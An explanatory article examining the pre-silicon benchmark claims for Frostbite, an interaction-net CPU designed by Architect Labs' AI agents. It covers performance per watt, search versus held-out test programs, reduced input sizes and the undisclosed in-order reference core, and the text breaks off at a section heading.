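# Architect Labs' Frostbite CPU: the benchmark results obtained before fabrication

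## What Frostbite is and what was measured

Frostbite is a design for a central processing unit (CPU), the part of a computer that runs programs. The startup Architect Labs published it on 18 November 2026 and credits the work to its AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, so all its performance figures are pre-silicon, meaning that they come from models and simulations. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports the main figure, an average of 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core across 25 test programs. Faisal's *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (2026) adds a second figure from the company, 8.77 times the performance per area.

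Architect Labs, a company in Palo Alto, California, builds AI software for designing chips. Ebrahim Hussain, its chief executive, and Aaditya Subedi founded it. The company launched publicly in June 2026 with $24 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026).

Both ratios compare Frostbite with a single commercial core, the reference core, which the company declines to name. The 4.59 is an average over 25 programs. The agents tuned the design on 10 of them (the search set) and had no access to the other 15 (the held-out set) until the final evaluation. The ratio was 6.02 on the search set and 3.83 on the held-out set. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, puts the held-out ratio directly under the headline, which seems appropriate.

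### Performance per watt and performance per area

Performance here means speed: how many times per second a processor can complete some fixed task. A watt is a rate too, one joule of energy per second. Dividing one rate by the other makes the seconds cancel:

performance per watt = (tasks per second) ÷ (joules per second) = tasks per joule

So for a fixed task, performance per watt is the inverse of the energy one run uses. As an invented example, suppose the reference core takes 2 seconds to finish a task and draws 0.5 watts on average, and compare it with two imaginary designs.

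| | Time per run | Average power | Energy per run | Runs per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference core | 2 s | 0.5 W | 1 J | 1 |
| Design A | 0.5 s | 0.436 W | 0.218 J | 4.59 |
| Design B | 4 s | 0.0545 W | 0.218 J | 4.59 |

Designs A and B both have 4.59 times the performance per watt of the reference core, so both do the task on about 22% of the energy (1 ÷ 4.59 ≈ 0.218). But A is four times as fast as the reference core, and B is half as fast. Having 4.59 times the performance per watt therefore doesn't mean that a design is 4.59 times as fast, or even that it is faster at all.

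Performance per area is speed divided by the chip area the design occupies. It matters mostly for cost. Factories make chips on silicon wafers of fixed size, so more copies of a smaller design fit on each wafer or on a single chip.

The two headline ratios allow a rough estimate of Frostbite's speed and power. Faisal gives the areas as 0.792 square millimetres for the part of Frostbite under test and 0.895 for the reference core. The size difference accounts for a factor of only 1.13. If the company used those areas for its 8.77, and averaged both headline ratios over the same programs in the same way, the rest of that ratio is speed, and Frostbite ran about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core (8.77 × 0.792 ÷ 0.895). Dividing 7.8 by 4.59 gives its power, about 1.7 times that of the reference core. By this estimate, Frostbite resembles design A more than design B, except that it draws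 more power than the reference core while it runs and saves energy by finishing much sooner.

Each of the 25 programs yields its own ratio, and the company combines them with a geometric mean, which is the 25th root of their product. This is the usual choice for benchmark ratios because the same machine comes out ahead whichever one is in the denominator. Suppose a new design is four times as good as an old one on one program and a quarter as good on another. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, which makes the new design look more than twice as good. With the new design in the denominator, the ratios become 0.25 and 4, and the same average makes the old design look more than twice as good. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 in both cases.

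It also allows a check on the published numbers. Ten ratios with a geometric mean of 6.02 and fifteen with a geometric mean of 3.83 should combine to

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) = 4.59

and they do. An ordinary weighted average of the two would have been 4.71.

The "22% of the energy" is best taken as a typical value for one program in the set. It is a geometric mean, which counts every program equally. If all 25 programs were run once on each machine, the saving in total energy would probably not be exactly 78%, because programs that use a lot of energy dominate the total.

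### In-order, out-of-order and superscalar cores

A core is the part of a CPU that executes a program, and a CPU may have one core or many. The program reaches it as a list of instructions, each a tiny operation such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". A clock inside the chip ticks hundreds of millions or billions of times per second, and each tick, or cycle, is a chance to start new instructions. Cores differ a great deal in how they use that chance. Take four instructions:

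1. Fetch a price from memory.
2. Add the tax to that price.
3. Multiply two other numbers that the core already holds.
4. Add one to the product.

The fetch can take a hundred cycles or more if the price is in main memory. Instruction 2 has to wait for it, but instructions 3 and 4 don't use the price and could go ahead.

An in-order core starts instructions in program order. Instruction 2 cannot start, so 3 and 4 wait behind it and the core sits idle. An out-of-order core starts each instruction when its inputs are ready, so it does the multiplication before the price arrives. It holds a pool of waiting instructions, checks every cycle which ones have their inputs, and afterwards puts the results back into program order, so the program behaves as if they had run in that order. The circuits for this take up area and use power every cycle. Fast laptop and server cores have them, but most small,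 economical cores do not.

A superscalar core, whether in-order or out-of-order, can start more than one instruction in the same cycle. A dual-issue core, the smallest kind, can start up to two. In the example, once the price arrives, a dual-issue in-order core could start instructions 2 and 3 together, since neither needs the other's result. It could not pair 3 with 4, because 4 needs the product.

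Architect Labs describes its reference core as a modern superscalar CPU, while TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) calls it a simple in-order design, like the small cores that phones use for light background tasks. Faisal describes it more fully as dual-issue and in-order, so both shorter descriptions are accurate. A reader who takes "modern superscalar CPU" to mean the main processor of a current laptop will imagine a much more powerful machine than the one Frostbite was compared with.

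### From RTL to tape-out

Chip designers describe a chip in stages, each with more physical detail than the last. How much anyone can know about the chip's speed and power depends on which stage the design has reached.

The first full description is at register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a small store that holds a value from one clock tick to the next, and an RTL description specifies how each register's next value follows from the current ones. Engineers write it as text, in languages such as Verilog. SiliconANGLE explains that pieces of Verilog all act at once, as circuits do, whereas the lines of an ordinary program run one after another. Engineers then check the RTL for errors by simulating it on many inputs. For some parts they also use formal verification, a mathematical method that covers all the states a block of circuitry can enter, including those that no test reached.

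Synthesis software translates RTL, which has no physical size, into a network of logic gates, the elementary circuits that compute functions such as "and" and "or". The gates come from a catalogue that lists the area, delay and energy of each gate in a particular manufacturing process. After synthesis, a designer can add up the areas and estimate the maximum clock speed. But the wire lengths are still guesses, and wires account for a good part of the delay and power in a modern chip.

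During layout, software assigns every gate a position and routes every wire. The result is a geometric plan of the chip in a file format called GDS, or GDSII in its current version. Estimates from a finished layout are more accurate than estimates from synthesis, and usually less favorable. Sending the finished layout to a factory is called tape-out. The factory returns chips some months later, and engineers can then measure their power use directly.

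Architect Labs' agents took Frostbite through all of this as far as a GDS layout. The company has not taped it out.

### Interaction nets

Frostbite differs from a conventional core in what it executes. The company's argument for this design starts with how ordinary programs are written. In most programming languages, any piece of code may read or change any variable, so the program text does not show which operations depend on which. The hardware has to assume that operations may depend on each other and work out the actual dependencies again while the program runs. The problem is worse in a chip with many cores. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close by, and when one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become out of date. A coherence protocol, a set of rules for tracking and cancelling stale copies, has to run all the time,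 which takes up chip area and uses power.

An interaction net is a way to write a program so that the dependencies stay visible. Yves Lafont introduced the idea in a conference paper, *Interaction Nets* (1990), drawing on Jean-Yves Girard's proof nets, which represent proofs in linear logic as graphs. In linear logic, an assumption is a resource that a proof normally has to use exactly once. The same "exactly once" rule applies in interaction nets, and most of the hardware argument depends on it.

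The program is a graph. Its nodes, which the literature calls "agents" (unrelated to AI agents), have ports, and each wire joins two ports. Every node has exactly one principal port and zero or more auxiliary ports. When a wire joins the principal ports of two nodes, they form an active pair, and only active pairs can change. A rule for that combination of nodes replaces the pair with a new piece of graph, which may be larger, smaller or only wires. *An Encoding of Interaction Nets in OCaml* (2025) states that the loose ends of the new piece must match the auxiliary ports of the old pair, so that the rest of the graph stays the same. Each replacement is called an interaction. The program finishes when no active pair with a rule remains, and the remaining graph is the answer.

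Adding whole numbers takes only three kinds of node. A Zero has just its principal port. A Successor, which stands for "one more than", has a principal port and one auxiliary port for the number that it is one more than. The number 1 is then a Successor wired to a Zero, and 2 is a Successor wired to a 1. A Plus has its principal port towards the first number, one auxiliary port for the second number and another for the answer. There are two rules:

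- When a Plus meets a Zero, both disappear, and the second number connects straight to the answer. (0 + *y* is *y*.)
- When a Plus meets a Successor, the Successor moves over to the answer side, and the Plus faces whatever number was behind it. (One more than *x*, plus *y*, is one more than *x* + *y*.)

Now take 1 + (0 + 1), a sum that *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) also uses as its example. The net has two Plus nodes. The outer one faces a 1, so it meets a Successor. The inner one faces a Zero. Both are in active pairs from the start, and both pairs can change in the same step. The outer Plus sends a Successor to the answer and now faces a Zero, while the inner Plus disappears and leaves its second number, 1. In the next step the outer Plus meets its Zero and disappears as well. What remains is a Successor on top of a 1, which is 2. The calculation took three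 interactions but only two steps, because two of the three happened together. (No practical machine would count like this. It would let a node hold an ordinary binary number and use a normal adder. The wiring works the same way.)

The result would have been the same if the inner pair had gone first or last. Each node has one principal port and a wire joins two ports, so a node can belong to only one active pair at a time. Replacing one pair removes only its own two nodes and connects a new piece to the loose ends, which leaves the other pair active. Replacing the two pairs in either order therefore gives the same graph. Any complete run can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring interactions like this, so all complete runs end in the same graph.

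Lafont's result also requires that each combination of two nodes have at most one rule, according to *Extending the Interaction Nets Calculus by Generic Rules* (2012). With more than one, the outcome would depend on which rule the machine picked.

*Δ-Nets* (2025) notes that every order that finishes takes the same number of interactions, as well as giving the same answer, and that separate processing units can apply the rules at the same time without synchronising. Some nets never finish because they rewrite themselves forever, just as some ordinary programs loop forever.

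In an ordinary program, by contrast, one core might add one to a shared variable while another doubles it. If the variable starts at 1, the result is 4 when the addition comes first and 3 when the doubling comes first. Programmers prevent such conflicts with locks, which make one core wait for the other, but forgetting a lock is a common source of bugs. These conflicts cannot happen in an interaction net because no two parts of the program can reach the same variable.

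A wire has two ends, so whatever is at one end has exactly one user at the other. A program must use a special node to copy a value it uses twice, and another to delete a value it no longer uses. XXIIVV's *interaction nets*, an introduction for people outside academia, shows how this works with three kinds of node, Delta, Gamma and Epsilon. When Epsilon, the eraser, meets a node with two auxiliary ports, that node disappears and an Epsilon appears on each of the two wires behind it, so deletion spreads through a structure until nothing remains. When a Delta meets a Gamma, they pass through each other and both are duplicated, which is how copying proceeds, one node at a time. Two nodes of the same kind cancel out. Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that a system with three symbols and six rules, one for each possible pairing, is universal, meaning it can express any computation.

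Because each value has a single owner, the hardware can keep it in a small memory next to the circuit that will use it. There is no second copy to go stale, so the hardware needs no coherence protocol. Architect Labs names this as one of two advantages. The other is that parallel work comes directly from the program, without threads, locks, or the machinery an out-of-order core uses to find it.

The second advantage, having no out-of-order machinery, cannot explain the 4.59 figure, because the reference core is in-order and has none either. Those savings would show in a comparison with a laptop or server core. Frostbite's lead over the reference core has to come from other things, such as doing more work at once and moving data over shorter distances.

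Interaction nets also have drawbacks. A conventional core can read the same table a thousand times by going to the same address, but a net needs either a thousand explicit copies or a program that passes the table from each user to the next. Rewriting the net takes work too, because the machine has to find active pairs, remove nodes and connect wires, where a conventional core would just do the addition. Whether the advantages outweigh these drawbacks depends on the program and can be tested with benchmarks.

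### Five queens

Architect Labs illustrates the parallelism with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. A conventional C++ program puts a queen in the first column, looks for a safe square in the second, and backs up when it gets stuck. The branches of this search are independent, since whether starting with a queen on the first row leads to a solution doesn't affect whether starting on the second row does. The program still explores them one at a time because its code specifies that order.

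As an interaction net, the same search takes 3,183 interactions, with a critical path of 262 steps. The critical path is the longest chain in which every interaction needs the result of the one before. No amount of hardware can shorten it. A machine that performs one interaction per step would need 3,183 steps, and a machine with unlimited parallel units would need 262. Dividing one by the other gives the average amount of work available at once:

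3,183 ÷ 262 ≈ 12.1

So about twelve interactions can run at each step. For the sum 1 + (0 + 1), the same division gives 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5.

*The Complexity of Interaction (Long Version)* (2015) shows that a standard computer can find, record and carry out an interaction in constant time and space, however large the net is. The number of interactions is therefore a fair measure of the net's work. It can't be used to compare the net with the C++ program, because an interaction and a machine instruction are different units. Twelvefold parallelism also does not mean that the puzzle runs twelve times as fast as it would on a conventional core.

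If each processing unit performs one interaction per step and moving data takes no time, a generous assumption, four units would need between 796 and 992 steps, making them 3.2 to 4 times as fast as one. The lower limit is the 3,183 interactions divided by four. The upper limit assumes that no unit sits idle while there is work to do. In any step, either all four units are busy, or every available interaction happens and the longest remaining chain gets shorter, and the second kind of step can occur at most 262 times. By the same reasoning, sixteen units would need between 262 and 444 steps, making them 7 to 12 times as fast as one. Four units would be busy nearly all the time on this puzzle, but some of the sixteen would often be idle because five queens is a small problem.

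Twelve is also an average. Few interactions are ready at the start of the search, and probably far more than twelve are ready in the middle. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* mentions nets with hundreds of thousands of active pairs at once, and also inherently sequential nets, where each interaction has to wait for the previous one. The notation cannot make those sequential nets parallel. The 25 test programs deliberately include some sequential programs.

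### Tiles, quads and the Vine language

Frostbite's hardware follows fairly directly from the model. The full design has 16 tiles in a four-by-four grid. Each tile is a small processing unit that rewrites the active pairs held in its own local memory.

For the performance figures, the company compared the reference core with one quad rather than all 16 tiles. Faisal describes a quad as a two-by-two block of tiles together with four L3 cache nodes. L3 is the third level of cache, a larger and slower store behind the ones closest to the processing units. A quad is slightly smaller than the reference core, so the comparison is between roughly equal areas of silicon, which seems sensible. Comparing all 16 tiles with one small core would have made the raw speed look better but been less informative. The L3 nodes also show that single ownership has not eliminated caches. The company claims only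 that it removes much of the area and power they take, which is more believable.

A program usually starts in one place and then branches out, so work has to move between tiles. In Frostbite, an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, which is called work stealing. According to TechSpot, nobody had asked the agents for this feature. Work stealing needs care on a conventional multicore chip, since the stolen task may share data with the tasks left behind. With interaction nets it is safe by construction, because the result doesn't depend on the order of interactions or the tile on which they happen. Moving nodes between tiles still takes time and energy, which may be why tiles take work only from their neighbours.

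An idle tile powers down when no neighbour has spare work, which improves performance per watt. If a program has only one interaction available at a time, one tile of the quad does all the work. The other three would add nothing to the speed, but if they stayed on they would still draw power and make performance per watt much lower. With them off, the quad behaves more like a single small tile, which is slow but uses little power. Powering down doesn't improve performance per area, because the quad still takes up the area of all four tiles.

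Programs for Frostbite are written in Vine, an experimental language from Tendrils Compute, a startup in Cambridge. TechSpot compares it to Rust, a widely used language with strict rules on which parts of a program may change a piece of data. InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025) describes Vine as statically typed, which means that before a program runs, the compiler checks what kind of data each part handles. Vine also mixes imperative programming, in which variables change step by step, with functional programming, in which functions turn inputs into outputs. Its documentation has a section on "Fork and Drop", the operations for duplicating and discarding a value, which correspond to the copying and erasing nodes described above. On an ordinary computer, Vine programs compile to Ivy, a low-level language of interaction combinators, and software called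 the Interaction Virtual Machine does the rewriting, whereas Frostbite does it in circuits.

Architect Labs also cites the Tendrils essay "On Interaction Nets" for the argument that such nets suit hardware. F4 Fund, an investment firm, says Tendrils is designing its own interaction-net computer, meant to scale to thousands of cores. The idea of building a general-purpose processor around interaction nets is therefore not unique to Frostbite, and the agents had a working language for such nets to build on. Architect Labs writes that Frostbite began with "zero architectural priors", and TechSpot reports that the agents arrived at interaction nets after combing through research papers and benchmarks, which may well be true. The agents' additions are in the lower-level design of the instruction set, tiles and circuits.

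Because Frostbite has a new instruction set, it cannot run software for the two common processor families, x86 in most PCs and servers and Arm in phones. The standard benchmark suites come as source code, mostly in C, C++ or Fortran, so each test program needs a version in Vine before it can run on Frostbite.

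## The 25 test programs and how the design was tuned on them

Before the agents designed anything, people at Architect Labs chose a set of programs that Frostbite "should do exceedingly well in". The same programs later served as the test, so the averages measure how Frostbite does at the kind of work it was meant for. Each program is a kernel, a small piece of code that does a single calculation such as sorting a list or encrypting a message. Real applications contain kernels like these, along with a lot of other code.

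The company grouped the programs by the structure of their work: many independent pieces, rounds of parallel work, long sequential chains, branches that depend on the data, and recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller parts of the problem. Asterisks mark five programs that the company added later.

| Group | Search set (10) | Held-out set (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | gemm (multiplies two matrices); chacha20 (encrypts data); spmv (multiplies a mostly empty matrix by a vector) | conv2d (applies a filter to an image); radixsort (sorts numbers digit by digit); pca* (finds the directions in which data vary most) |
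| Staged | fft (splits a signal into frequencies); binomial (probably prices a financial option) | lcs (finds the longest sequence two texts share); bfs (explores a graph level by level); emeans (probably sorts points into clusters); lu solve* (solves linear equations); fea* (finite element analysis, for example of stress in a structure) |
| Sequential | biquad (filters a signal such as sound); sha256 (computes a file's cryptographic fingerprint) | huffman (codes common symbols in fewer bits); kalman* (estimates a position or other state from noisy measurements) |
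| Branching | json (reads structured text) | randomforest (classifies data by a vote of decision trees); lz4* (decompresses data) |
| Recursive | mergesort (sorts by merging sorted halves); nqueens (places queens on a chessboard) | quicksort (sorts by splitting around a chosen value); kdtree (organises points in space); fib (computes Fibonacci numbers) |

The two cryptographic programs show how much the groups differ. Both work in 64-byte blocks. ChaCha20 computes each block's key material from the key and the block's number, so a machine with enough units could do all the blocks at once. SHA-256 starts each block's calculation from the previous block's result, so extra tiles would be mostly idle. The FFT is in between, because a 1,024-point transform takes ten rounds of 512 independent calculations, and each round needs the results of the one before.

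The parallel, staged and recursive groups contain 18 of the 25 programs, and nearly all of those have plenty of parallel work. The headline average counts every program equally, so the mix of programs determines how much each kind of work counts, and this mix suits a design built around parallelism. It is reasonable for signal processing or scientific computing. For a machine that mostly parses text and follows branches, the seven programs in the other two groups are a better guide to performance than the average of all 25.

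### How the agents used the search set

The agents began with research papers and existing benchmarks. They wrote Python models to roughly estimate how competing architectures would behave, and narrowed them to one. They then wrote a 141-page specification for it, covering the programming model, the chip's main blocks, and the runtime, which manages a program while it runs.

After the agents generated the first RTL, it became clear that many of the specification's numbers were far off, and some were physically impossible according to TechSpot, so the team deleted it. This seems sensible, since any agent that kept using the document would have built its errors into the design.

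From then on, groups of agents repeatedly proposed changes in parallel, using separate working copies of the project's files, and tested each change on a fast software model of the whole chip. Faisal reports that the team wrote its system model, Arcmodel, in its own specification language, ASL, so that the agents would not have to work from ambiguous English. The company considered 58 design ideas and kept 37. Its project timeline ends with ablations, experiments that remove a feature to measure how much it contributed.

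The agents used the search set to tune the design. A change that speeds up matrix multiplication may slow down a JSON parser, and an agent can only see this by running both. Testing 58 ideas on ten programs takes at least 580 runs, and more if the agents tried variants, so they needed a fast model. Any error in that model could have led the agents to choose the wrong changes.

### What the held-out set can and cannot catch

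Keeping the changes that help ten particular programs carries a risk that statisticians call overfitting: the design may get better at those ten and no better at anything else. The effect can be large even when every change is worthless. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 58 changes does nothing for programs in general but happens to move the average of the ten search programs up or down by 2.4%, at random. The designers keep the ones that move it up, about 29 of them:

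1.024²⁹ ≈ 2

The design now looks twice as good on the search set, with no improvement elsewhere.

Testing on held-out programs exposes this kind of luck, because worthless changes are as likely to hurt those programs as to help them, and their effects roughly cancel out. If the agents had no access to the 15 held-out programs, such luck cannot explain Frostbite's lead of 3.83 on them.

The gap between the search and held-out scores could come from overfitting or from a search set whose programs happened to suit the design from the start. Running an early version of Frostbite on both sets would help separate these explanations. If the early version already had a similar gap, the choice of programs would account for most of it.

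The held-out set is also a limited test because people chose both sets from the same five groups, and many of the held-out programs have a close relative in the search set. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort a list by dividing it, conv2d and gemm both add up long series of products in a regular pattern, and kalman and biquad both update a running state with each new measurement. The held-out score is therefore good evidence about other kernels of these types, but weak evidence about a compiler or a database.

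The held-out programs are also standard textbook material. Agents that had read existing benchmarks could guess that a test suite would include a quicksort and a graph search, even without seeing the code. This seems a minor problem, because a human architect would guess the same. A more serious problem is that any error common to both sets goes unnoticed. For example, if the power estimates understate the energy needed to move data between tiles, Frostbite will look more efficient than it is on all 25 programs.

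The company's post is inconsistent about whether all 25 programs were in the original suite. Its abstract calls them "initially chosen" workloads, but its body says that the company later added five practical programs to the held-out set: the Kalman filter, PCA, finite element analysis, LU solve and LZ4 decompression. Without them there are 20 programs, ten in each set. The post does not say when the company added these five. Choosing them before anyone had seen a held-out score would only make the test broader, but if the company chose them afterwards, it could have favoured programs that Frostbite runs well, perhaps without meaning to.

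There is no sign that this happened, and the five added programs are closer to real jobs than a Fibonacci program is. They also could not have produced the result on their own. Even if Frostbite's average lead on them had been twice its lead on the original ten, the lead on the original ten would still average about 3.0 (3.83 ÷ 2^(1/3)).

### Inputs at one 64th of the usual size

The FFT, radix sort and LU programs follow SPLASH-2, a suite of parallel programs that Stanford researchers published in 1995, but their inputs are 64 times smaller. Architect Labs says the regular sizes are not suitable for exploratory work. LU is presumably the "lu solve" in the table, the only program there with LU in its name.

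Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, estimate that a simulator that models every clock cycle would take weeks to months to run one full program from SPEC CPU 2026, the current standard suite for processors. The usual remedy is to simulate a few short intervals and extrapolate, but the most widely used method for choosing the intervals gave errors of up to 43% in their tests. Shrinking the input also shortens the simulation, and it at least lets the program run from beginning to end.

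The company's explanation fits only one of the three programs well: the FFT, which is in the search set and which the agents ran repeatedly. Radix sort and LU are in the held-out set, so they weren't needed for exploration. Larger inputs might have been practical for those two, although the detailed simulations behind power estimates are also slow.

SPLASH-2's standard FFT works on 65,536 complex numbers, which take up 1 megabyte at 16 bytes each. A 64th of that is 1,024 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. The standard LU problem is a 512-by-512 matrix of 2 megabytes, and a 64th of that is a 64-by-64 matrix of 32 kilobytes. The nine server processors tested in *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) have first-level data caches of 32 to 64 kilobytes per core, and small in-order cores often have 32 kilobytes. At these reduced sizes, each program's main data fits or very nearly fits in the fastest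 cache of an ordinary core.

Small inputs change what the programs test. A cache miss happens when a core needs a value that its cache does not hold and has to fetch it from somewhere slower. Some misses are unavoidable because the core has never used the value before. Others happen because the cache ran out of room and dropped a value that the core needed again, and small inputs remove most of these.

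The first sort then matters more, especially for LU. Factorising an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes about 2*n*³/3 arithmetic operations on *n*² values, or 2*n*/3 operations per value. This comes to 341 operations per value at the standard size and 43 at the reduced size. The time spent fetching each value is therefore spread over an eighth as much arithmetic, unless the data are already in the cache when timing starts.

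It is unclear which of the two designs benefits more from small inputs. The reference core benefits more in one respect, because it is in-order and would be idle more often on a full-size input, whereas a tile could in principle work on other active pairs while it waits for a missing value.

However, a net takes up more memory than a plain array because each node records its connections as well as its value. As the input grows, it would therefore overflow the tiles' local memories sooner than the same data would overflow a cache of equal size. The tiles would then have to use the L3 nodes and main memory, and would lose some of the benefit of keeping data close by.

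Main memory also uses energy of its own, and much of that is the same whichever processor asks for the data. Suppose the reference core uses 1 joule on a task and Frostbite uses 0.218, and suppose a larger input makes each of them spend another 0.5 joules on main memory. The ratio drops from 4.59 to

(1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.218 + 0.5) ≈ 2.1

even though neither processor has become any less efficient. The numbers are invented, but the ratio would move in this direction for any program that relies heavily on main memory, provided that the measurement includes the memory's energy.

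Small inputs can also leave parallel hardware partly idle, as in the puzzle with five queens. This probably made little difference to the FFT, because its 512 independent calculations per round are enough to occupy four tiles. The 32,768 in the full-size version would not keep them much busier.

The SPEC programs also come with smaller inputs, and Lin and colleagues measured their effect on a real Intel server processor. With the medium-sized inputs, 36 of the 52 programs stayed within 20% of their full-size speed, measured in instructions per clock cycle, but two ran 2.4 to 2.5 times as fast as they did at full size. Cache behavior was less consistent. The database program SQLite ran at about its full-size speed but had only 29% as many last-level cache misses per instruction.

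That processor has a 105-megabyte L3 cache and can work around some misses by executing instructions out of order, so a small in-order core would probably be more sensitive to input size. Lin and colleagues conclude that the medium inputs are good enough to estimate speed roughly but not to study the memory system, and that the smallest inputs are not representative at all. This matters for Frostbite because one of the two advantages its designers expected from interaction nets is a simpler and cheaper memory system.

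### SPEC CPU, Embench and CoreMark

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit organisation that has published processor benchmarks since the late 1980s. In May it released SPEC CPU 2026, which has 52 benchmarks, most of them derived from real applications. Several do the same sort of job as a program in the Frostbite suite but have far more code, whereas a quicksort fits on one page. SPEC's line counts, which include comments and blank lines, are 58,000 for the compression program zstd, 2.5 million for the finite element program femflow and 3.8 million for the C compiler GCC.

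Large programs put pressure on the instruction cache, the small memory that holds the code a core is about to run. Li and colleagues counted 2.26 misses in this cache per thousand instructions for one group of SPEC's integer programs, and 17.41 for DCPerf, a suite that imitates the services of large data centres. Matrix multiplication, which they tested by itself, had the lowest instruction-side pressure of any group they measured. The processors mispredicted only 0.013 branches per thousand instructions while running it, compared with 1.43 for the SPEC group. It did use the data caches heavily, but its matrices had 8,192 rows and columns, and a multiplication small enough to simulate quickly would put little pressure on those caches.

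How well Frostbite would run large programs is an open question. Kernels don't test this, because their code is small enough to stay close to the circuits that run it. Frostbite's tiles are small, so with a program of several million lines they would presumably have to keep fetching code from further away. This would slow the reference core too, perhaps more than Frostbite, perhaps less.

The programs also differ in length. A 1,024-point FFT consists of 5,120 small calculations. If each takes 30 instructions, which is a guess, a conventional core needs about 150,000 instructions to finish the FFT. The shortest program in SPEC's throughput suites, which run several copies of a program side by side, takes 494 billion, or roughly three million times as many. Long programs pass through phases. When Lin and colleagues sampled the throughput programs every 10 milliseconds, behaviour changed during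 the run for more than half of the 90 inputs. A kernel that finishes in less than a millisecond is too short to go through such phases.

SPEC's programs also run under a full operating system such as Linux, which allocates their memory, opens their files and translates their memory addresses into physical ones. Benchmark kernels need hardly any of this once their input is in memory. Even SPEC CPU is not intended to stress networking, graphics or input and output, so a processor could do well on it and still make a poor web server.

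Twenty-five programs are enough for a test if they are sufficiently varied. Li and colleagues found that four or five programs from each of SPEC's four suites preserve at least 96% of the full suite's behaviour. The Frostbite programs use a good variety of algorithms but differ very little in code size.

The test programs are closer in size to the benchmarks for embedded processors, the small chips inside appliances and sensors. CoreMark processes lists, multiplies small matrices, runs a state machine and computes checksums, by default on about 2 kilobytes of data. Embench contains about twenty small programs for devices that may have no operating system. Like the Frostbite suite, it includes SHA-256, Huffman coding and matrix multiplication. The Frostbite suite covers more algorithms than CoreMark and, unlike both embedded benchmarks, was designed to include several forms of parallelism.

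Results from the established suites are easier to compare because other people have run the same code under the same rules. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that built a processor for RISC-V, an existing open instruction set, and reports a CoreMark score that anyone can compare with published scores for other chips. To run CoreMark on Frostbite, someone would first have to translate it into Vine, but CoreMark's rules do not allow changes to the benchmark's core code.

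The SPLASH-2 programs in the Frostbite suite differ from the originals in both size and language, and translation can change how a benchmark behaves. According to Tom's Hardware, SPEC left the AI programs llama.cpp and whisper.cpp out of its new suite because portable versions, without the usual processor-specific instructions, behaved too differently from the real ones. SPEC also lists slightly modified versions of well-known benchmarks as a common source of trouble and recommends describing the changes exactly.

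SPEC's rules would also have ruled out an official version of Frostbite's headline figure, because they allow clearly marked estimates of speed but not estimates of energy, and any figure obtained before fabrication is an estimate. Designers can still use the suite privately before fabrication. In its release announcement, SPEC (2026) recommends it to users of gem5, a processor simulator, for testing new ideas. A Vine version of one mid-sized program, such as zstd, would be better evidence of how Frostbite handles large code than ten more kernels.

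## The core Frostbite was compared with

The headline ratios depend on the reference core as much as on Frostbite, since an inefficient reference core would also raise them. Little is public about this core, which Architect Labs won't name, citing legal reasons. It is a dual-issue, in-order design with an area of 0.895 square millimetres. The company calls it "silicon-proven", meaning that real chips already contain it.

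An existing commercial core is a better baseline than one built for the comparison. If the company had asked its agents to design a plain conventional core, outsiders couldn't have known how much care went into it. "Silicon-proven" describes the commercial core's history, though, and doesn't mean that anyone measured a real chip for this comparison. TechSpot writes that every power figure comes from models.

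### An in-order core can be superscalar

Like the reference core, Intel's original Pentium, from 1993, was superscalar and in-order. It could start two instructions per cycle, in program order. Fog (2024), in *The microarchitecture of Intel, AMD, and VIA CPUs*, excludes the Pentium and its successor, the Pentium MMX, from the chapter on out-of-order execution.

"Superscalar" therefore covers a wide range of processors. It includes Crestmont, the small core that Intel put in its Meteor Lake laptop chips to save power. According to Chips and Cheese's *Meteor Lake's E-Cores*, Crestmont is out-of-order and six instructions wide, comparable in width to Intel's and AMD's high-performance cores. That is three times the width of the reference core, so Frostbite did not beat the best processor available.

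### One quad against one core

The quad has an area of 0.792 square millimetres, 88% of the reference core's. A single tile with one L3 node takes up about 0.2 square millimetres, so about four and a half of them would fit in the area of the reference core. All 16 tiles would take up at least 3.2 square millimetres, or about three and a half times the reference core's area.

Matching the areas shows whether chip designers with a bit less than a square millimetre of silicon would do better to build one conventional core or four tiles. Equal areas also put the two designs on a similar footing for silicon cost and for leakage, the current that transistors lose even when idle. A one-to-one comparison would have matched a tile with a core more than four times its size.

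One objection is that the test compares four tiles working in parallel with a single thread, which is one sequence of instructions running on one core. Someone running a parallel program on a conventional chip would split it across several cores. The objection is strong for raw speed. The two headline ratios imply that the quad was roughly 7.8 times as fast as the reference core, and four reference cores sharing the work perfectly would reduce that to about 2 times.

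The objection applies much less to the headline ratios. Four reference cores would be at most four times as fast as one, but they would draw four times the power and take up four times the area, so their performance per watt and per area would be no better. In practice both would probably be slightly worse, because threads wait for each other and the cores have to keep their caches consistent.

One exception is that several cores can share some parts, such as a large cache. If the reference core draws 0.5 watts and 0.1 watts of that goes to parts that four cores could share, four cores would draw 1.7 watts instead of 2, and performance per watt would rise by 18%.

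The other exception is voltage, which could matter more. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches grows with the square of the voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If two reference cores ran at half the usual clock speed, and this allowed a voltage 20% lower, they would together do as much work per second as one core at full speed, but each operation would take only 64% of the switching energy (0.8² = 0.64). Ignoring leakage, Frostbite's lead in performance per watt would fall from 4.59 to 2.9. Its lead in performance per area would double to 17.5, because two reference cores take up twice the silicon of one.

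The example is invented, but this trade-off is standard in chip design, and Frostbite's design may already involve it. According to Faisal, its final layout runs at 500 MHz, which is slow for a 7-nanometre design. A fair test of the parallel programs would let the conventional side spread its work over several slow cores too. The sequential programs don't raise this problem, because extra cores wouldn't speed them up.

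### Whether an in-order core is an easy opponent

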